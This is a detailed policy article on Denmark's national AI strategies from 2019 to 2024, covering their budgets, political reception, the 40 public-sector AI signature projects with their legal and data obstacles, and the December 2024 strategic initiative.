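# Denmark's national AI strategies, from the 2019 strategy to the 2024 strategic initiative

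## What the March 2019 strategy promised and how it was received

Denmark's national AI strategies set out successive governments' plans for how the country should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs published the first, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 March 2019. A second, shorter document followed in December 2024.

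Denmark's parliament and ministries make law and national policy, but municipalities and regions run most of the welfare state. The 98 municipalities run services such as schools, elderly care and job centres, and the five regions run the hospitals. A minister who wants something new in local services usually has to bargain for it. Each year the government negotiates local budgets with KL (Local Government Denmark), which represents the municipalities, and Danish Regions, which represents the regions. The resulting deals are called economy agreements. The 2019 strategy's best-known measure, a series of publicly funded AI trials called signature projects, went through these agreements.

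By 2019 the Danish state was already highly digitised. Citizens logged in to public services with a national digital ID and got letters from the authorities in a digital mailbox. In 2017, 83% of Danes were confident in how public bodies handled personal information, according to Statistics Denmark, and the government aimed to raise that share to 90% before 2024.

Few Danish organisations used AI when the strategy was published. The strategy reported that 5% of businesses used it in 2018, and one in five of those with 250 or more employees. These figures left out the smallest firms and defined AI as machine learning, software that learns patterns from data. A survey by the IT company KMD found that 3% of municipalities used AI, although 55% expected to have it working in some area within three years. The systems in use, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, each did one narrow task,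 such as recognising images or sorting enquiries.

### A front-runner in responsible AI

The government's vision was for Denmark to lead in the responsible development and use of AI, with the emphasis on "responsible". The two ministries wrote that the US and China were investing heavily but with little regard for ethics or privacy, and that Europe and Denmark should not copy them. They wanted Danish companies to build responsibility into their business models and hoped this would give them a competitive advantage at home and abroad, but did not estimate how large it would be. They cited the consultancy McKinsey on the growth potential of AI in general, without giving a figure, and added that Denmark could hardly realise all of it.

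The strategy set four objectives under its vision: a common ethical and human-centred basis for AI, Danish research in the field, business growth from developing and using AI, and world-class public services. It grouped its measures into four focus areas, each addressing an obstacle the ministries had identified. "A responsible foundation" addressed the lack of common ethical guidelines. "More and better data" addressed the problem that Danish is a small language and developers mostly build for English. "Strong competences and new knowledge" addressed the shortage of specialists (60% of the businesses that had tried to recruit IT specialists reported difficulties). "Increased investment" addressed the low level of private investment, where Denmark trailed Sweden, Finland and Israel even after adjustment for population.

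The government also picked four priority sectors: healthcare, energy and utilities, agriculture, and transport. It chose them because they already had good data. The strategy set no targets for them and left the responsible ministries to formulate objectives later.

### The six principles

Six ethical principles were to guide everyone who builds or uses AI in Denmark: self-determination, dignity, responsibility, explainability, equality and justice, and development. Self-determination means that people continue to make informed and independent decisions. Dignity rules out AI that injures people, infringes their rights or undermines democratic processes. Responsibility means that a human can always answer for a decision based on AI. Equality and justice requires active work against bias based on, for example, ethnicity, sexuality or gender. Development means seeking solutions that bring society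 the greatest possible progress, which makes it more an encouragement than a limit.

The ministries defined explainability as the ability to describe, control and restore the data behind a result, along with the underlying logic and the consequences. If a system identifies an unemployed person as likely to stay unemployed, the job centre should be able to trace why, but it need not publish the algorithm. The ministries stopped short of full transparency because private companies have trade secrets to protect. Public authorities had a special responsibility to be open, and Danish laws on public administration and access to files bind them in a way that they do not bind firms. The strategy does not settle what should happen when an authority uses a system from a company with trade secrets. This gap matters because the signature projects were meant to be collaborations between public bodies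 and private suppliers.

The document's other recurring idea is that AI should support human decisions, not replace them. A doctor, for example, should still make the final diagnosis. The ministries argued that trust grows between people and that technology must not change this. The responsibility principle supports the same idea, because people can only answer for decisions they have made. In one of the ministries' examples, from the Capital Region, software from the company Corti listened in on emergency calls and put an alert on the staff's screen when it detected heart failure, but the staff still decided what to do. The software identified 84% of cases, against 73% for the staff alone.

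The strategy did not have the force of law. The binding rules were still the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Danish administrative law, and a working group from several ministries was to examine whether existing legislation was adequate for AI.

### Twenty-four initiatives, or twenty

The strategy gives its total as 24 initiatives, but its focus areas list only 20, and the ministries never said what the other four were. They could be the four priority sectors, which the list at the back puts after the 20 numbered initiatives. They could also be four unnumbered pilot projects described in the text: a chatbot for the Ministry of Education, automatic recognition of buildings in aerial photographs, intelligent crop irrigation, and a trial of location data from mobile phones.

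The initiatives also varied in substance. One was to talk with research foundations about whether AI projects fitted their application categories, and another was to explore a possible investment agreement with the EU. More substantial ones included several on data ethics, which followed recommendations from an expert group under the Disruption Council, a forum the government had set up to discuss technology and the future of work.

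The quickest result was the Data Ethics Council. The government had promised to set it up in 2019 to make recommendations and support public debate, and it started work that May as an independent body, according to the European Commission's February 2020 country report, *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*. A toolbox to help companies handle data ethically followed in December.

Two other measures for business took longer. Both survived a change of government, but neither was in force by February 2020. The first was an amendment to the Financial Statements Act that would require the largest companies to report on their data-ethics policies. The Commission recorded that the new government planned to present the bill that spring, modelled on existing rules for explaining social responsibility policies. The second was a data-ethics label to help consumers recognise firms that follow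 the ethical principles. By then it had merged with a cybersecurity label into a single seal, which a consortium of consumer groups, research institutes and industry expected to launch in the first half of 2020.

### The money

The strategy's own budget was DKK 60 million for 2019 to 2027. The ministries presented it alongside two much larger sums that readers could easily mistake for AI spending.

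The first of the larger sums was DKK 295 million for research in the 2019 budget. It came from the research reserve, which the parties in parliament divide among research purposes each year. Innovation Fund Denmark received DKK 215 million for "new technological possibilities", including DKK 100 million for a national research centre for digital technologies. The Independent Research Fund Denmark received the other DKK 80 million for digital technologies "including" AI. Some of this would reach AI researchers, but the budget contained no figure for their share.

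The other was an investment budget of DKK 410 million for 2018 to 2022, meant for new technology and digital welfare solutions in municipalities and regions. Only DKK 200 million of this was new, and the rest came from initiatives already under way. The new money was not yet agreed, and the official fact sheet, the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Danish National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the government's ambition.

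The three sums total DKK 765 million, of which the strategy's own money is about 8%. Computer Weekly's *Danish government injects €200m into AI R&D* gave a higher figure for spending on digital and AI research and pilot projects, the equivalent of about DKK 1.5 billion.

A month after the launch, the business ministry sent parliament's Finance Committee a request that set out only DKK 7.5 million a year for 2019 to 2022 (Erhvervsministeriet, *Aktstykke nr. 139*, 2019). That totals DKK 30 million, half of the DKK 60 million.

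| Purpose | DKK million, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|
| Investment pool for AI companies (loss reserve) | 10.0 |
| Intelligent crop irrigation | 4.5 |
| Methods for transparent use of AI by authorities | 3.8 |
| International standards for AI | 3.0 |
| Location data from mobile phones | 2.5 |
| Public datasets and trials with them | 2.0 |
| Automatic recognition of buildings in aerial photographs | 1.8 |
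| Security and AI | 1.6 |
| Review of legislation | 0.5 |
| Danish language resource | 0.3 |
| Total | 30.0 |

Only seven of the 20 numbered initiatives appear here, along with three of the four pilot projects. The Data Ethics Council and the label are not included, so they did not depend on this money to continue.

The strategy presented the language resource as one of its central initiatives. It would be a free collection of recorded speech, text and dictionaries that anyone could use to build software that processes Danish, so that each company working in Danish would not have to pay for such material itself. Yet the strategy budgeted DKK 0.3 million for it, a fifteenth of what the irrigation project got. Either the ministries expected money from elsewhere or they meant to do little more than gather existing material.

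The five public datasets were a more modest promise. The government would work with businesses and researchers to identify them during 2020 and 2021, and would make them available for developing AI. They would contain no personal data and could cover, for example, traffic patterns, language, or weather and climate. The datasets and the trials with them shared DKK 0.5 million a year.

The investment pool, the largest item, was for companies with a business model based on AI and would be run by the state's Danish Growth Fund. The government had announced DKK 20 million for it over four years, and private investors would add about as much, for a total of some DKK 40 million. But Erhvervsministeriet asked for only DKK 10 million in appropriations, as a reserve against losses. The rest of the government's share was permission for the Growth Fund to borrow up to DKK 10 million with a state guarantee.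 If the investments did well, the state would get back what was left of the reserve when it closed the accounts in 2032.

All the money was to come from a state budget reserve for following up the Disruption Council's work. The ministry requested only the 2019 instalment, a detail that became important within months. Funding for later years would have to go into the 2020 budget, after an election.

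### Reception in 2019

The government launched the strategy at a digital summit with the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, on the programme. Erhvervsministeriet's *Digitalt Topmøde 2019* (2019) lists two respondents to the ministers' presentation: Kristian Wendelboe, chief executive of KL, and Thomas Bolander, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Denmark. The ministers emphasised different things in the press release, *Denmark should be a frontrunner in responsible development and use* (Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, 2019). Rasmus Jarlov, the business minister, expected the strategy to benefit "companies in particular", while Tommy Ahlers, the minister for higher education and science, spoke of "hazardous elements" in AI and the need to build it on Danish values such as trust and transparency.

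The technical press largely accepted the strategy's ambition without question. Computer Weekly's *Danish government launches national AI strategy* described Denmark as preparing to be a trailblazer.

A column in the local-government newspaper Kommunen, *Politisk bullshit-bingo om kunstig intelligens*, was much more critical. The columnist counted 49 uses of the word "ethical" in about 60 pages and took them as a sign of nervousness about citizens who were already unhappy with unethical decisions and poorer services. The columnist also saw strong signs of McKinsey's influence and of lobbying by technology companies. The point about McKinsey has some basis, because the ministries relied on the firm for the estimate of growth potential, the comparison of investment between countries and the claim that few Danish organisations had strategic priorities for AI. McKinsey sells advice on AI and so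 has an interest in making the opportunity look large, though this does not make its figures wrong.

The more serious complaint concerned citizens' legal position. Kommunen's columnist found surprisingly little about legal safeguards (the English edition uses the phrase "due process" only a handful of times). The column called the promise of transparency a rubber word, since authorities would not have to explain their algorithms in full and business interests could limit openness further. It described an American defendant who asked which factors a sentencing algorithm had weighed, and how heavily, and was refused because the algorithm was a trade secret. The case shows how the gap in the explainability principle, discussed above, can affect a person. The part of the strategy that comes closest to addressing this complaint is a project to develop and test methods for transparent use of AI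 in public decisions. The project was sensible, but it was research into how to meet the requirements and gave citizens no new right.

The columnist did credit the government with becoming more cautious about taking humans out of the process, after earlier plans had pointed towards far more fully automated decisions. But the columnist doubted the strategy's other promises, above all that algorithms would be free of prejudice and their data free of errors. If the authorities had to meet that standard first, the columnist argued, decades would pass before they could use AI at all.

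### After the election

Løkke Rasmussen's centre-right coalition lost the June 2019 election less than three months after releasing the strategy, and a Social Democratic minority government under Mette Frederiksen took over. In September, Sophie Løhde, who had helped launch the strategy as minister for public sector innovation and was now in opposition, asked the new finance minister whether the government agreed with the strategy's vision and initiatives.

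In his October reply, *Svar på Finansudvalgets spørgsmål nr. 61*, Nicolai Wammen (2019) agreed that Denmark needed an AI strategy and supported the focus on data ethics and responsible use. The finance and business ministers would share responsibility for the strategy. Wammen cautioned that Denmark should use AI where it made sense, and not uncritically in every situation, least of all where society's weakest citizens were concerned. The government would evaluate the individual initiatives before deciding what to do next.

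Their funding was already ending. In November 2019 an opposition member, Troels Lund Poulsen, asked what the government's technology priorities were now that the Disruption Council reserve was to disappear. In her answer, *Aktstykke spørgsmål nr. 2 (aktstykke nr. 34)* (2019), the research minister, Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen, did not dispute that the reserve was ending. She pointed to digital skills for teachers and students, a trial of technology teaching in schools, and research funding for 2020 that prioritised green research. New technology still had a share of the research money, but she did not mention the AI strategy. In a speech the following February, *Ane Halsboe-Jørgensens tale ved informationsmødet om projektet "Algoritmer, data og demokrati"* (2020), she argued that Denmark should approach AI both constructively and critically.

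It is unclear exactly how much money remained. The Commission reported in February 2020 that the government had reprioritised the strategy's budget and cut it by a little under half. Because the Commission gave the amounts in euros and repeated a faulty conversion from the strategy, the reduced budget could be anywhere from DKK 33 million to DKK 37 million. That range is hard to reconcile with the loss of the whole reserve, which would have left only the first year's DKK 7.5 million, unless the government found replacement money for some of the measures.

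The business organisation Dansk Erhverv was harsher in *Ny ambitiøs og ansvarlig AI-satsning* (2023). It wrote that the strategy had been ambitious, but that its funding was lost to budget cuts and most of the 24 initiatives were never carried out. Dansk Erhverv was arguing for a new programme with DKK 500 million for AI projects, half of it from private sources. Its account is probably too harsh on the data-ethics measures, which cost little and went ahead, but it is more plausible for the measures funded from the reserve. The investment pool was due to receive three quarters of its loss reserve after 2019, and in February 2020 the Commission still described the pool as something the Growth Fund would launch. The business ministry had asked for DKK 0.5 million to start work on the public datasets in 2019, but the government was to identify the five datasets during 2020 and 2021, and the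 money for those years was in doubt.

The language resource continued with other funding. In March 2021 Dennis Flydtkjær of the Danish People's Party asked how the government had used funds from a digitalisation pact and from the economy agreements for 2020 to promote Danish language technology, beyond creating the database at sprogteknologi.dk, a catalogue describing language resources. In its answer, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Svar på Indenrigs- og Boligudvalgets spørgsmål nr. 172* (2021), the government said the aim was to collect, develop and display such resources to support AI in Danish. How to give developers enough Danish text was still unresolved in 2024, when a later government decided to release more of it.

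The government also promised in the 2019 strategy to evaluate it every year. In October 2019, Wammen repeated the intention to evaluate it, and in February 2020, a few weeks before the strategy's first anniversary, the Commission still listed an evaluation among the government's plans. It is not clear that one ever took place. In November 2023, the Conservative member Mona Juul asked the minister for digitalisation whether there were plans to update the 2019 strategy, according to Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Mona Juul (KF)* (2023).

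## The 40 public-sector pilot projects, 2020 to 2024

The signature projects escaped the cuts that hit much of the 2019 strategy because their money came from the economy agreements. In the agreements for 2020, the government, KL and Danish Regions set up an investment fund of up to DKK 200 million for 2019 to 2022. This matched the new money the previous government had hoped for but not secured. The fund invested DKK 187 million in 40 projects, according to Ratner and Joergensen, an average of about DKK 4.7 million each.

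The projects came in three rounds, with 15 in 2020, 13 in 2021 and 12 in 2022. Municipalities and regions ran 20 each. The first round had seven municipal and eight regional projects (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Pixi-udgave* (2021)). All the regional projects were in health, while the municipal ones covered elderly care and social services, job centres, administration and, from the second round, climate.

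The three parties wanted to improve public services, but also to learn where AI did not work. In the later rounds they required more mature applicants and systems that other authorities could adopt. The fund paid only for development, so each municipality or hospital had to pay for everyday use from its own budget. 88% of them developed a new system for the project, and only 9% bought an existing one.

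### Three reviews

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Agency for Digital Government, followed the projects from the start. For its *Temperaturmåling af signaturprojekterne* (2021), the agency interviewed the leaders of all 15 first-round projects about a year after they began. Just over half had trouble getting data out of existing IT systems, in some cases because a supplier charged the authority for access to its own data. The leaders were also unsure how to interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), especially when they wanted to reuse data collected for another purpose. They most wanted legal help: an overview of the rules, common guidance and authoritative interpretations.

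The agency was hopeful about several projects. It said a method for scanning cancer patients with less radiation at Rigshospitalet, a large hospital in Copenhagen, was close to implementation. Three years later the method was still in testing.

The second review, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Status på signaturprojekterne 2022* (2023), appeared in February 2023, by which time the fund had supported all 40 projects. Data and legal issues were again the main problems.

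The third and fullest review is Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024), which the consultancy Deloitte produced that November for the agency, KL and Danish Regions. In spring 2024 Deloitte collected 34 questionnaire responses, half from regional projects and half from municipal ones. The responses covered 37 of the 40 projects, because three projects had led to later signature projects that answered for both. Of the remaining three, two had lost the staff who knew about them and one had never started. Deloitte also read the projects' own reports and held a focus group, in which no regional project took part. Most of the evidence therefore comes from project staff describing their own work, in a review for the bodies that had backed the projects.

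The evaluators' list of projects gives this status for spring 2024:

| Status | Municipal | Regional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and in use | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Finished, not in use | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Still running | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The 16 are not all dead ends, since three of them passed their work on to another signature project.

Elsewhere the evaluators give the number of projects still running as 15 and as 11. The figure of 15 excludes three of the 18 that already reported savings. The figure of 11 cannot be reconciled with the others. The evaluators reach it by counting separately five projects that organisations continued after the funding ended, but they also include these five in the 18, which would leave 13. The figure of 18 is the most reliable because it matches the project list.

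No later count seems to exist. The Agency for Digital Government's *Signature projects with artificial intelligence in the regions and municipalities* still lists 22 completed projects, six of them in use, and 18 ongoing. The researchers Küçüksu and Olsen also use the figure of six out of 22 in a later article. It is unclear how many of the 18 ongoing projects have since come into use. Because 15 of them are regional, the result for hospitals is largely unknown.

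The stricter selection seems to have helped. *Bilag 1. Oversigt over signaturprojekterne*, the annex to Laage-Thomsen and Ratner's *Kunstig intelligens i den offentlige forvaltning*, groups all 40 projects by round. Combining it with the evaluators' list shows that ten first-round projects had finished by spring 2024, of which only one was in use. Twelve projects from the two later rounds had finished, of which five were in use. However, one of those five continued a first-round project, so the later rounds' better result is partly due to work from the first.

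### What went wrong

Every project that answered the questionnaire reported some benefit, but mostly learning. While 82% reported that staff had gained skills, only 26% reported greater efficiency.

Data problems were the most common difficulty, affecting 79%. Municipal staff record information to handle cases, not to train software, often in free text and in different ways. Their practices also change. Aalborg and Rødovre were building a tool to help assign people to rehabilitation, using Rødovre's cases from 2019 to 2022, but Rødovre had changed how it assessed such cases in the meantime. A caseworker had to reclassify 432 old cases, and the project discarded another 690.

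Legal problems affected 68% of respondents. The hardest problem was finding a legal basis, a legal rule that permits an authority to process personal data for a given purpose. Of all respondents, 35% had trouble finding one for developing their system and 29% for using it. The evaluators expected the 29% to rise as more projects approached everyday use.

Ethics, the main theme of the 2019 strategy, caused the fewest difficulties, at 29%. None of the projects in administration or in technical and environmental services reported any. But the strategy's principles had not settled the matter. Sønderborg, a municipality in southern Jutland, complained that it could not tell when it had done enough, because there were no minimum requirements for ethical work.

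Of the 16 projects that finished without coming into use, four gave legal obstacles as the main reason and four said that their system did not perform well enough. The rest had problems with resources, data or organisation. These causes overlap. Aarhus, for example, built a tool to identify the most urgent reports of concern sent to its social services. For legal reasons, the model used only the report itself and did not combine data from several systems. Caseworkers could check those other systems, so they had more information than the model used, and the tool added too little to be worth using. The project counts as a performance failure, although the legal limits contributed to it.

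Projects could also run out of money between development and use. Lillebælt Hospital developed a system to help doctors diagnose emergency patients from blood and urine tests. The project team expected it to cut deaths among these patients by 10–20% and to save up to DKK 22.7 million a year. Nobody had confirmed these estimates, because the hospital could not afford the validation study.

### Køge's warning tool

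The clearest legal failure was the project in Køge, a municipality south of Copenhagen that wanted to detect illness early among people receiving home care or home nursing. Its tool combined data from the municipality's care records and Sundhedsplatformen, the hospitals' electronic patient record, to predict who would be admitted to hospital within 30 days. Home nurses tried the tool in their work. It placed each person in one of three risk groups and showed the ten factors that most affected the score, according to Laage-Thomsen and Ratner, so the nurses had at least a partial explanation of each warning.

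The tool flagged about 50% of the people who were admitted to hospital within the next 30 days, and about 80% of its warnings were right. For every 100 people admitted, it would give about 62 warnings, about 12 of them false, and miss 50 people.

The tool was a useful supplement to the nurses' judgement but could not replace it, because it missed half the admissions. The figures measure only how well the tool predicted admissions, not how many the nurses could have prevented.

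Køge ended its project before the tool came into use because it could not find a clear legal basis for the tool's profiling, the legal term for automatically assessing individuals to predict something about them. Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, regards profiling as especially intrusive, so an authority that wants to use it needs a clear legal basis in the legislation for its own field, such as health or social services.

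Projects could get as far as a working tool because the law is more permissive about research. Some relied on section 10 of the Data Protection Act, which allows personal data to be processed for research. An authority can use it to train a model on old records and test how well the model predicts. But once a nurse uses the model's score to decide whom to visit, the purpose is care, so section 10 no longer applies and the authority needs a new legal basis. Datatilsynet made a similar distinction in a Copenhagen case, finding that the Social Services Act gave the municipality a sufficient basis to develop and train an algorithm, but not to put it into use.

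The rules also became clearer while the projects were under way. Frederiksberg first planned a tool to help job centres decide whether to sanction unemployed people who missed meetings, then switched to predicting who would be unemployed only briefly. In June 2022 Datatilsynet ruled that tools of this type were profiling, for which municipalities had no specific legal basis in employment law. A reform then took away the job centres' contact with people in their first months of unemployment, and the project closed early. All four employment projects finished without a system in use, though not all for legal reasons. Odense's tool for recommending job-centre programmes was not accurate or useful enough.

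### Cars and mail

The most widely used system, FleetOptimiser, came from Syddjurs, a municipality in eastern Jutland. It simulates how well other combinations of cars and bicycles would have handled the trips that municipal staff have already driven. A manager can then see how many vehicles each site needs.

Aarhus used FleetOptimiser in its home care service and found that it had 13 cars too many. It cut the fleet by 30%. The municipality estimated that this could save DKK 3 million over five years, a quarter of the fleet's cost, and 49.4 tonnes of CO2. By 2024, 12 authorities used FleetOptimiser and two more were introducing it.

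It is debatable how much of this was AI. Laage-Thomsen and Ratner point out that most of FleetOptimiser is symbolic AI, which follows rules people have written rather than learning patterns from data. The project team reported that it had done its best to make sure essential parts of the system could count as AI.

The neighbouring municipality of Norddjurs has a system that uses the text of incoming mail to send it to the right department. The system learned from how staff had sorted earlier messages. Norddjurs had a pilot before the signature projects began, improved it in the first round and received money in the third to spread it to other municipalities, seven of which used it by 2024. The project also tried to file the messages automatically, but this did not succeed because practice varied too much and the gain was small.

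The evaluators credit the Norddjurs system with a "distribution rate" of 80%. This indicates how much of the mail the system sorts, but not how many working hours it saves. Few of the projects could put a figure on their savings:

| Project | Reported as achieved | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Building applications, Copenhagen | 5 full-time equivalents; 18 minutes less per case at registration | – |
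| FleetOptimiser, as used in Aarhus | Home-care fleet 30% smaller | DKK 3 million and 49.4 tonnes of CO2 over five years |
| Mail sorting, Norddjurs | Distribution rate of 80% | – |
| Telephone voice assistant, Roskilde | About 500 fewer calls a month for staff | – |
| Requests for access to files, Sønderborg | – | Up to 50% less handling time |
| Use of school buildings, GovTech Midtjylland (still running) | – | DKK 150 million a year if all municipalities adopt it |

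The best-documented labour saving from the AI fund came from ordinary automation. Only Copenhagen reported a saving in full-time equivalents (one is the work of a full-time employee for a year), and its system contains no machine learning. The municipality had planned to use machine learning to screen building applications, but stopped after the Schrems II judgment, in which the EU's highest court restricted transfers of personal data to the United States. It instead put into use seven software robots that carry out fixed routines. It had also paid for part of the work through a project of its own.

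### Should authorities start with the simple tasks?

The evaluators concluded that projects did best where the law was simple. They advised municipalities and regions to begin with high-volume tasks that have little effect on citizens' rights, such as administrative work, even if managers find them boring. They said authorities would see gains sooner this way and could use the experience later in more sensitive areas.

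Laage-Thomsen and Ratner's classification supports this. They counted 13 systems for predictive decision support, such as Køge's, and 18 that prioritise or make suggestions, for example by ranking X-rays or finding similar cases. Another six automate administrative steps, as in Norddjurs, and three were too undeveloped to classify. By 2024, three of the six administrative systems and three of the 18 that prioritise or make suggestions were in use, but none of the 13 predictive ones were. The pattern is just as clear when the projects are sorted by what their systems assess. Eighteen projects had systems that assessed individual people, and none of these projects had finished with a system in use.

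Eleven of those 18 projects were still running, so this does not prove that such systems fail. Hospital projects need clinical trials, and many also have to meet the EU's rules for medical devices, so they would take longer than a mail sorter even if they all succeeded. One of them, Region Zealand's tool for predicting complications after bowel cancer surgery, was already in clinical testing. The region reported fewer complications, shorter hospital stays and fewer readmissions, but gave no figures.

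AI systems can also come into use in sensitive fields. Sønderborg uses a system called RefCase to help caseworkers with applications for body-worn aids. It reads health information, gives an overview of the case and finds similar earlier ones, but it does not predict anything about the applicant or propose a decision. A system's function thus seems to matter more than its field, and the evaluators say much the same about the differences between fields.

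The advice is sound for a single municipality, which cannot change the law. As national policy, it would fall well short of the government's aims in 2019, when it sought world-class public services and made healthcare a priority sector. Efficient mail sorting can free staff for other work, but the unfinished hospital projects aimed to improve the detection of illness. Two teams at Rigshospitalet had preliminary results. One found that it could do a type of scan with 5% of the normal radiation dose, or in one or two minutes instead of 20. The other raised the share of growth-restricted foetuses that ultrasound detects from 60% to about 80%.

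The evaluators did not think local authorities could solve the legal problem alone. Participants saw a mismatch between national ambitions and the guidance they received, and several authorities had each paid separately for the same legal analyses. Küçüksu and Olsen write that some municipalities were so afraid of breaking the rules that they shut down their systems, regardless of what the systems did.

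Most of what the project leaders had asked for in 2021 was still being requested in 2024. The Digitaliseringsstyrelsen evaluators recommended that central authorities identify "green zones" where AI is clearly lawful, and that the state examine whether each sector's laws allow enough use of it. They also suggested offering binding answers to legal questions for a fee, as the Danish tax authorities already do for taxpayers.

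## From the digitalisation strategies to the AI initiative of December 2024

For most of the time the signature projects ran, Danish governments treated AI as one part of general digital policy. The Social Democratic government published a national digitalisation strategy in 2022. It drew on the 2021 recommendations of the Digitalisation Partnership, a group of business leaders, researchers, unions, employers, KL and Danish Regions.

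The 2022 strategy did not replace the 2019 AI strategy. The next government, a coalition of the Social Democrats, Venstre and the Moderates, published Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Danmarks digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023), which still gave March 2019 as the date of the latest Danish AI strategy. Its review of recent digital investments highlighted cybersecurity, digital services for citizens and help for smaller firms, none of them specific to AI.

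The coalition published its digitalisation strategy in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The strategy had 25 measures and about DKK 800 million over four years, and made AI one of three priorities, alongside digital skills and the green transition. The government wrote that AI was moving so fast that its effects were hard to predict, and promised entirely new strategic work on it. It had not yet decided what that work would consist of, but it would set money aside and publish a vision paper as a first step.

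The only other AI measure was a regulatory sandbox, in which the authorities advise selected companies and public bodies on the rules while they develop their systems. It was meant to stop projects from failing because of legal uncertainty. The advice could help an authority that was unsure how to interpret the law, but not one that lacked a legal basis, as Køge did.

### The agreement of 8 February 2024

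All 11 parties in parliament signed Regeringen's *Aftale om ambitiøs og ansvarlig strategi for Danmarks digitale udvikling* (2024), a package of DKK 740.1 million for 2024 to 2027. It gave DKK 61 million to a "strategic initiative" for AI and DKK 17 million to the sandbox, together about a tenth of the total. Technology teaching in schools got DKK 160 million, and a programme for data from utility companies got DKK 71.5 million.

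The parties postponed the decision on the DKK 61 million until later in the year, but mentioned Danish language resources and "a possible Danish language model" as options. In April, members of four parties asked how the ministry could already divide the money between years when nobody had negotiated its use. The digitalisation minister, Bjerre (2024), answered that the parties had seen and accepted the yearly amounts during the negotiations, but did not explain how the ministry had arrived at them.

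In Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Redegørelse om Danmarks Digitale Udvikling 2024* (2024), the minister, Marie Bjerre, called the result Denmark's first comprehensive digitalisation strategy. This overstates its novelty, since her ministry had acknowledged the 2022 strategy a few months earlier. In another answer to parliament that year, Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet admitted that Denmark did not yet have the best possible conditions for using and developing AI. Asked about progress in the summer, Bjerre (2024) said she would present the AI initiative in the autumn.

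### What the government was asked for

The most detailed requests came from Digitaliseringsrådet, the Digitalisation Council, which the government had appointed in 2022 to advise it. On 20 February 2024 the council made 23 recommendations, several of which dealt with the legal problems that had held back the signature projects. It asked the state to issue authoritative interpretations of the rules, and to write a legal basis into legislation where society had an interest in developing, running and retraining an AI system. A model trained on old records can become less accurate as practice changes, and an authority may need permission to use new records to retrain it.

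Business groups put more weight on growth and leadership. *Danmark i front med AI* (2024), a paper from the IT industry association IT-Branchen, used a McKinsey estimate that 62% of Danes' working time could be automated and that generative AI could take over tasks equal to 20% of hours worked. From this, IT-Branchen estimated DKK 230–290 billion of extra prosperity. These figures are estimates of potential, and both McKinsey and the IT industry have an interest in high estimates.

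Dansk Erhverv assembled an AI coalition that made 25 recommendations for turning Denmark into a leading AI country in 2025. The first was that the prime minister should lead a coordinated national effort. The coalition also wanted a responsible framework for using Danish language data, and named a lack of investment as one of the main barriers.

| Request | Made by | Position in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
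| A national AI taskforce | Digitaliseringsrådet | Met, but the council had wanted private companies to take part as well |
| At least one national sandbox | Digitaliseringsrådet | Met; the parties had agreed on it 12 days before the request |
| Researchers' help in developing systems | Digitaliseringsrådet | Met on paper, through a new centre |
| Authoritative interpretations of the law | Digitaliseringsrådet | Partly met, through guidance and the sandbox |
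| Concrete political goals | Digitaliseringsrådet | Left to the AI Taskforce |
| A legal basis in legislation | Digitaliseringsrådet | Not met; the AI Taskforce could propose changes |
| A framework for Danish language data | Dansk Erhverv | Partly met, through the release of text data |
| Leadership by the prime minister | Dansk Erhverv | Not met; the finance and digitalisation ministers took the lead |

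### A document in a hurry

The government launched the initiative on 2 December 2024, by which time Caroline Stage had succeeded Bjerre. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Strategisk indsats for kunstig intelligens* (2024) is 28 pages long, less than half the length of the 2019 strategy. The vision paper promised in 2023 seems to have shrunk to two of those pages, which set out three guiding principles:

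1. Denmark should develop and use AI with citizens' fundamental rights at the centre and in line with Danish values.
2. Danish companies should be globally competitive, with the best possible conditions for developing, using and selling responsible AI.
3. Denmark should lead the world in using AI in the public sector, to free up labour, reduce administration and raise quality.

Only the first limits what anyone may do with AI, while the other two are ambitions. Explainability was one of the six principles in 2019 but is no longer a separate principle, although the government expected the language models to be transparent.

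One likely reason is that the government could now refer to binding law on many matters for which an earlier government had written voluntary principles. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses, such as social scoring, and places strict requirements on high-risk ones, such as software that selects job applicants. Chatbots must meet transparency rules, while spam filters face no new obligations.

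The change in tone goes further. In the foreword, the government wrote that society should be "more worried about doing too little than about doing a little too much", and it described a shared duty not to fall behind in the international race. In 2019 the ministries had presented the US and China mainly as examples to avoid.

In October 2019, Nicolai Wammen, who had become finance minister after that year's election, warned against using AI uncritically. At the 2024 launch, according to Elektronikfokus' *Strategisk politisk indsats skal bane vej for AI i Danmark*, he talked about letting AI check X-rays for fractures to save specialists' time. The document also gives the example of breast cancer screening, where AI can replace one of the two specialists who normally assess each scan. A doctor still looks at every scan, so this is consistent with the 2019 idea that AI should support human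 decisions, but it applies that idea much more loosely.

The government argued that it had public support. In February 2024 the ministry and the foundation TrygFonden had brought together 356 people for a two-day hearing on AI. In a survey beforehand, 78% of respondents expected AI to benefit Danish companies over the next 20 years, while 61% expected it to benefit society and 45% employees. Participants became somewhat more positive overall during the hearing, and a majority wanted regulation. The ministry had sent the survey to more than 25,000 people and received just over 1,500 answers, about 6%, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

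The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes the initiative as building on efforts to carry out the 2019 strategy. The government did not assess those efforts in the new document and mentioned the 40 signature projects only briefly, as a source of advice for other authorities.

### The AI Taskforce

The AI Taskforce was the most ambitious part of the document, and the government had already agreed on it with KL and Danish Regions in the economy agreements for 2025. Its job is to spread AI through the public sector on a large scale, whereas the signature projects had mostly been separate local trials.

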